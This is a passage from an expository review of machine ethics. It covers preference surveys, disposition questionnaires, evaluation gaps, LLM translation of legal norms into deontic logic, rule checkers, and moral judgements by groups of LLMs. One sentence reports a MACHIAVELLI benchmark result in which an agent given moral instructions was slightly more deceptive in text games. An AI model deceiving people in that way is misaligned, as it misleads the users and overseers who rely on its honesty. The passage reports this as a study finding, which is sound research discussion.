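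The researchers used these answers to build a model of conditional preferences, like the one that ranked the dogs and fences earlier. They added a layer between the situation and the verdict. The place and the reason for cutting determine how the model interprets a person's estimates. Each estimate then predicts a yes or a no, and the model goes with the majority. The researchers trained the model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. It predicted the verdicts slightly better than several standard machine-learning methods.

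The result is encouraging, but the model learns a separate prediction for each reason, so the test shows only that it can predict further answers about familiar reasons. People can also judge new reasons easily, and a designer would most like to copy that ability.

### Recording one person's dispositions

In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) aim to represent one person's ethics so that a digital assistant can act on that person's behalf in everyday matters. They treat a moral preference as a disposition, a tendency to act a certain way in certain circumstances, just as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped.

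The assistant learns these dispositions from a questionnaire. In one scenario, the gate of a private park is open, nobody is around, and there is ripe fruit on the trees. The user says whether they would take some and scores four possible reasons from 1 to 5. The designers have already scored the same action themselves:

| Reason | Designers' score for taking fruit | User's score |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences for others | 1 | 1 |
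| Consequences for me | 4 | 5 |
| Social norms | 1 | 1 |
| Personal experience | 3 | 5 |

To measure how similar the two sets of scores are, the program adds up the smaller score in each row and divides by the sum of the larger scores, which gives 9/12 = 0.75. In the example, the program counts an answer as consistent if the similarity is above 0.7, so it records a disposition to take the fruit. When the user later faces a similar situation with similar options, the assistant can recommend the corresponding action. For instance, it might offer the user's place in an electronic queue to someone in a wheelchair.

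The designers' judgement still affects the outcome. If they had scored personal experience 2 instead of 3, the similarity would have been 8/12, or about 0.67, and the program would have recorded nothing. The questionnaire's wording may matter too. The original asked whether the user would "steal some" fruit, and Donati and colleagues changed this to "grab one".

It is also unclear how far a recorded choice extends to new situations. Donati and colleagues note that someone may choose the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but choose the peach when there is no pear. If moral choices also depend on which options are available, an assistant can't safely infer what its user would do with a different set. The paper leaves designers to decide what the assistant should do when no record matches exactly. It presents a model without collecting any data, so whether real users would recognise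 themselves in the result is still untested.

### Why preferences do not settle what is right

Even if these records were perfectly accurate, they would only show a designer what people approve of, and people can approve of something wrong. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that until about 150 years ago, much of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable. A program that learned its ranking from a survey at the time would have learned to accept slavery, and more survey data would not have corrected the error.

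Asking experts instead of the public avoids this problem only if the experts are right, and moral philosophers disagree about fundamental questions. The law offers a clearer standard but does not cover most of everyday morality. For example, lying is usually legal, but few people would want a machine that lies to them constantly.

Even as evidence of what people think, a survey about what Hal is allowed to do may not apply to his robot. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and others in which people judged the same behaviour in a trolley dilemma differently depending on whether the agent was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot.

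Donati and colleagues state that eliciting a preference does not mean endorsing it. Their assistant may act on the user's preferences only within limits set by law and shared ethical standards, so the hardest questions have to be settled before the questionnaire begins.

Surveys are still useful. If nearly everyone rejects a designer's ranking, the designer has a strong reason to reconsider it, and a survey can reveal considerations that the designer forgot. The question about everyone cutting in line is a good example, because it provides a reason that a critic can examine, not only a verdict. But surveys help least with strict dilemmas. If 60% of people would rescue the swimmer and 40% would refuse to push, the designer learns that the case is controversial, which was probably already clear.

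### How researchers have evaluated these systems

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. More than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. About half of the rest used tests against an outside standard, and the others used formal proofs. The survey lists Bonnemains and colleagues' program among those without any evaluation.

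A proof, like the verification of the unmanned aircraft, shows that a program follows its specification. A test requires a standard of correct behaviour, for which the researchers used the opinions of ordinary people or experts, or the law. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for the field and no consensus on what counts as correct output, so even the systems with test results are hard to compare.

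Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person first had to convert the situation into a suitable form. Such a system could agree with the experts in every test even though a researcher had done the difficult part by deciding which facts to enter.

Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that the lack of an agreed standard may matter little in practice. They reason that extremely difficult moral decisions are rare in ordinary life and that people widely agree about most others, so designers can keep their machines to mundane tasks. This is sensible advice for someone building a delivery robot, but it provides no evidence that methods for resolving dilemmas work well.

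These figures are six years old, and newer surveys do not seem to replace them. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review of agents that learn from rewards, calls the 2020 survey the only systematic review of machine ethics. It adds that any such review will probably miss some work because the field is small and has no clear boundaries.

Some later studies have much better measurements. In the gathering game, for example, the measure was how often all the agents survived, which needs no interpretation. But the researchers also wrote the game, including its options, effects and rewards. Kolker and colleagues did the same for Hal's story, as did Gasparini and colleagues for the harbour. Success in these settings shows that a method can work when the inputs are right. A field test would also have to show that the system gets its inputs right with real sensors and with people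 who behave in ways the designers did not expect.

### Turning text into norms with language models

Language models could take over some of the encoding. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) tried this with law in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*. They cite anecdotal reports that an experienced person can formalise only four or five pages of legal text a day.

The source text was the customer complaints section of an Australian telecommunications code. One model split the text into short passages, and various models then translated each passage into defeasible deontic logic, the fast but restricted logic that Stenseke describes. Each rule in this logic has some conditions and one conclusion. If two rules conflict, a priority between them determines which prevails.

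Evaluators first checked whether the translation covered the whole passage. They then checked each rule for correct syntax, correct meaning, the right type of norm, appropriate conditions and clear names, in that order. A rule earned a fifth of a point for each check it passed before its first failure. The passage's score was the average of its rules' scores, halved if the translation was incomplete.

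With an early version of the instructions, one model turned a permission to close a complaint into an obligation. Others added conditions that were not in the text, or mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or". One translation correctly listed four situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the rule that it must otherwise keep the complaint open. If the four rules were flawless in every other way, this translation would score 0.5. That seems too high, because a program that relied on it would never classify closing a complaint as forbidden. Horner and colleagues also use a stricter score that counts only perfect translations, which is a better guide for a system that has to act on the result.

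The reported agreement between the models' translations and those by experts was promising, particularly when the models had good instructions. But the same model sometimes translated the same passage differently, even with settings intended to prevent this, so two copies of a robot could start with different norms.

*PolicyKG* (2026) reports accuracy on a narrower task, identifying which type of norm a sentence expresses. Mistral 7B, a small language model, classified 443 rules from institutional policies with 86.9% accuracy. A much simpler statistical method, which counts words and looks for markers of obligation and permission, reached 90.3% after training on labelled rules from the same collection. On a sample of 50 rules, two other small models reached 88% and Mistral reached 84%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

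With an accuracy of 87%, the model would classify all the rules in a set of ten correctly only about a quarter of the time, if its mistakes were independent. A single mistake can create a dilemma or hide one. For example, if the model labels "staff may report the incident" as an obligation, that obligation may conflict with a duty of confidentiality that staff could still have met under the permission.

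Larger models would probably do better. Size mattered in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which includes some problems about what must or might be true. These problems do not measure reasoning about duties, but their logical structure is similar to that of reasoning about what people must or may do. On one type of inference, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 42% of the time on average, and never when the content was nonsensical. Its average rose to 98% when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. GPT-4o got every problem of this type right, with or without step-by-step reasoning. These results show that a small model can fail at an inference because of its subject matter, even when its logical form is unchanged.

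Laws and policies are also easier to translate than most dilemmas, because somebody has already tried to state the norms precisely. Nobody has done this for the robot at the bridge, so a model that reads a description of the scene has to determine which norms apply as well as how to formalize them.

### Checking a choice against explicit rules

Once the rules are available, a program can use them to check what a language model proposes to do. For example, suppose a model that handles complaints for a telephone company decides to close one. The program finds the rule that the company must keep complaints open, then looks for an applicable rule that conflicts with it. It finds that the company may close a complaint if the customer agrees. This exception has priority, so the program approves the decision if the customer agreed and blocks it if not.

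The check is quick and anyone can follow it. But the model still has to read the correspondence and report whether the customer agreed. If it mistakes "I'll think about it" for consent, the checker will approve the decision. Like other permissibility tests, the checker needs a ranking for strict dilemmas.

A designer can instead put moral instructions in the model's prompt and let the model apply them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) compares agents with and without such instructions on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures harmful behaviour in text-based games. The agent with moral instructions behaved better on every measure except deception, where it was slightly worse. This is good evidence that instructions influence behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the agent can handle dilemmas, because an agent can do less harm overall without a consistent way to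 choose between two duties.

### Groups of models

A group of language models can also discuss a dilemma before deciding. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects their judgements. The researchers gave six models a standard set of moral dilemmas, first individually and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The copies discussed each dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement. The copies rated how acceptable it was to cause harm for the greater good on a scale from 1 to 7, and each ended with a private reflection. The researchers ran every trial three times.

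Groups gave higher ratings than individual models, most clearly in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five others. In those dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not differ significantly between groups and individual models. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly from each other.

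All six models showed the effect, but its size varied widely. The odds rose by a factor of about 5.2 for Gemma 3 and about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the change was significant only in groups of three. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these sizes may not apply to current ones.

Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for the greater good. An earlier study attributed this to people paying more attention to consequences when they decide together. Keshmirian and colleagues found other patterns in the language models that varied by model. Some groups gave less weight to moral norms, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

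The experiment shows that testing one model is not enough to predict what several copies will decide. It doesn't show whether the groups' judgements were better or worse, because it has no independent standard of the right answer. Explicit rankings avoid the prediction problem, because three copies of the harbour planner with the same severity levels and information will agree from the start, and exchanging messages will not change the levels. Jiminy can reach a conclusion that no single stakeholder's norms support, but its record shows which arguments produced it. Copies of a language model also leave a transcript, but it may not show why their ratings changed.

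### Explicit rules or learned judgement?

The case for explicit rules is that people can inspect them, prove things about them, and use them to explain a decision. By inspecting the rules, Dennis and Fisher found out why their smart home would leave people in a fire. If the home had used learned judgement instead, they might have seen the same behaviour in a test but been unable to trace it to the value of electricity. These benefits are not automatic, however. In the 2020 survey, only about 35% of the systems explained their output, although most used some form of logic or explicit calculation.

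The case for learned judgement is that no list of rules covers every situation. Read literally, a rule against vehicles in a park keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs but lets in drones, which may be as disruptive as cars. A designer can add exceptions, but only for cases that somebody has thought of. A language model is trained on descriptions of many kinds of situations, so it may correctly let an ambulance in even if nobody has listed that exception. It may also make exceptions it should not, and it is difficult to predict when.

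Which approach is better probably depends on the input. A ranking of values should be explicit because it can be short, it applies to many cases, and the people it affects have a strong interest in being able to dispute it. Options and facts vary widely from case to case, so a learned model has an advantage in supplying them, provided that designers measure how often it misreads a situation separately from whether they like its final choice.

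At the bridge, for example, a language model might generate the option of asking the person in the way to step aside, which no ranking of the two original duties would produce. Asking might remove the conflict, but the robot would still need the ranking if the person refused to move.
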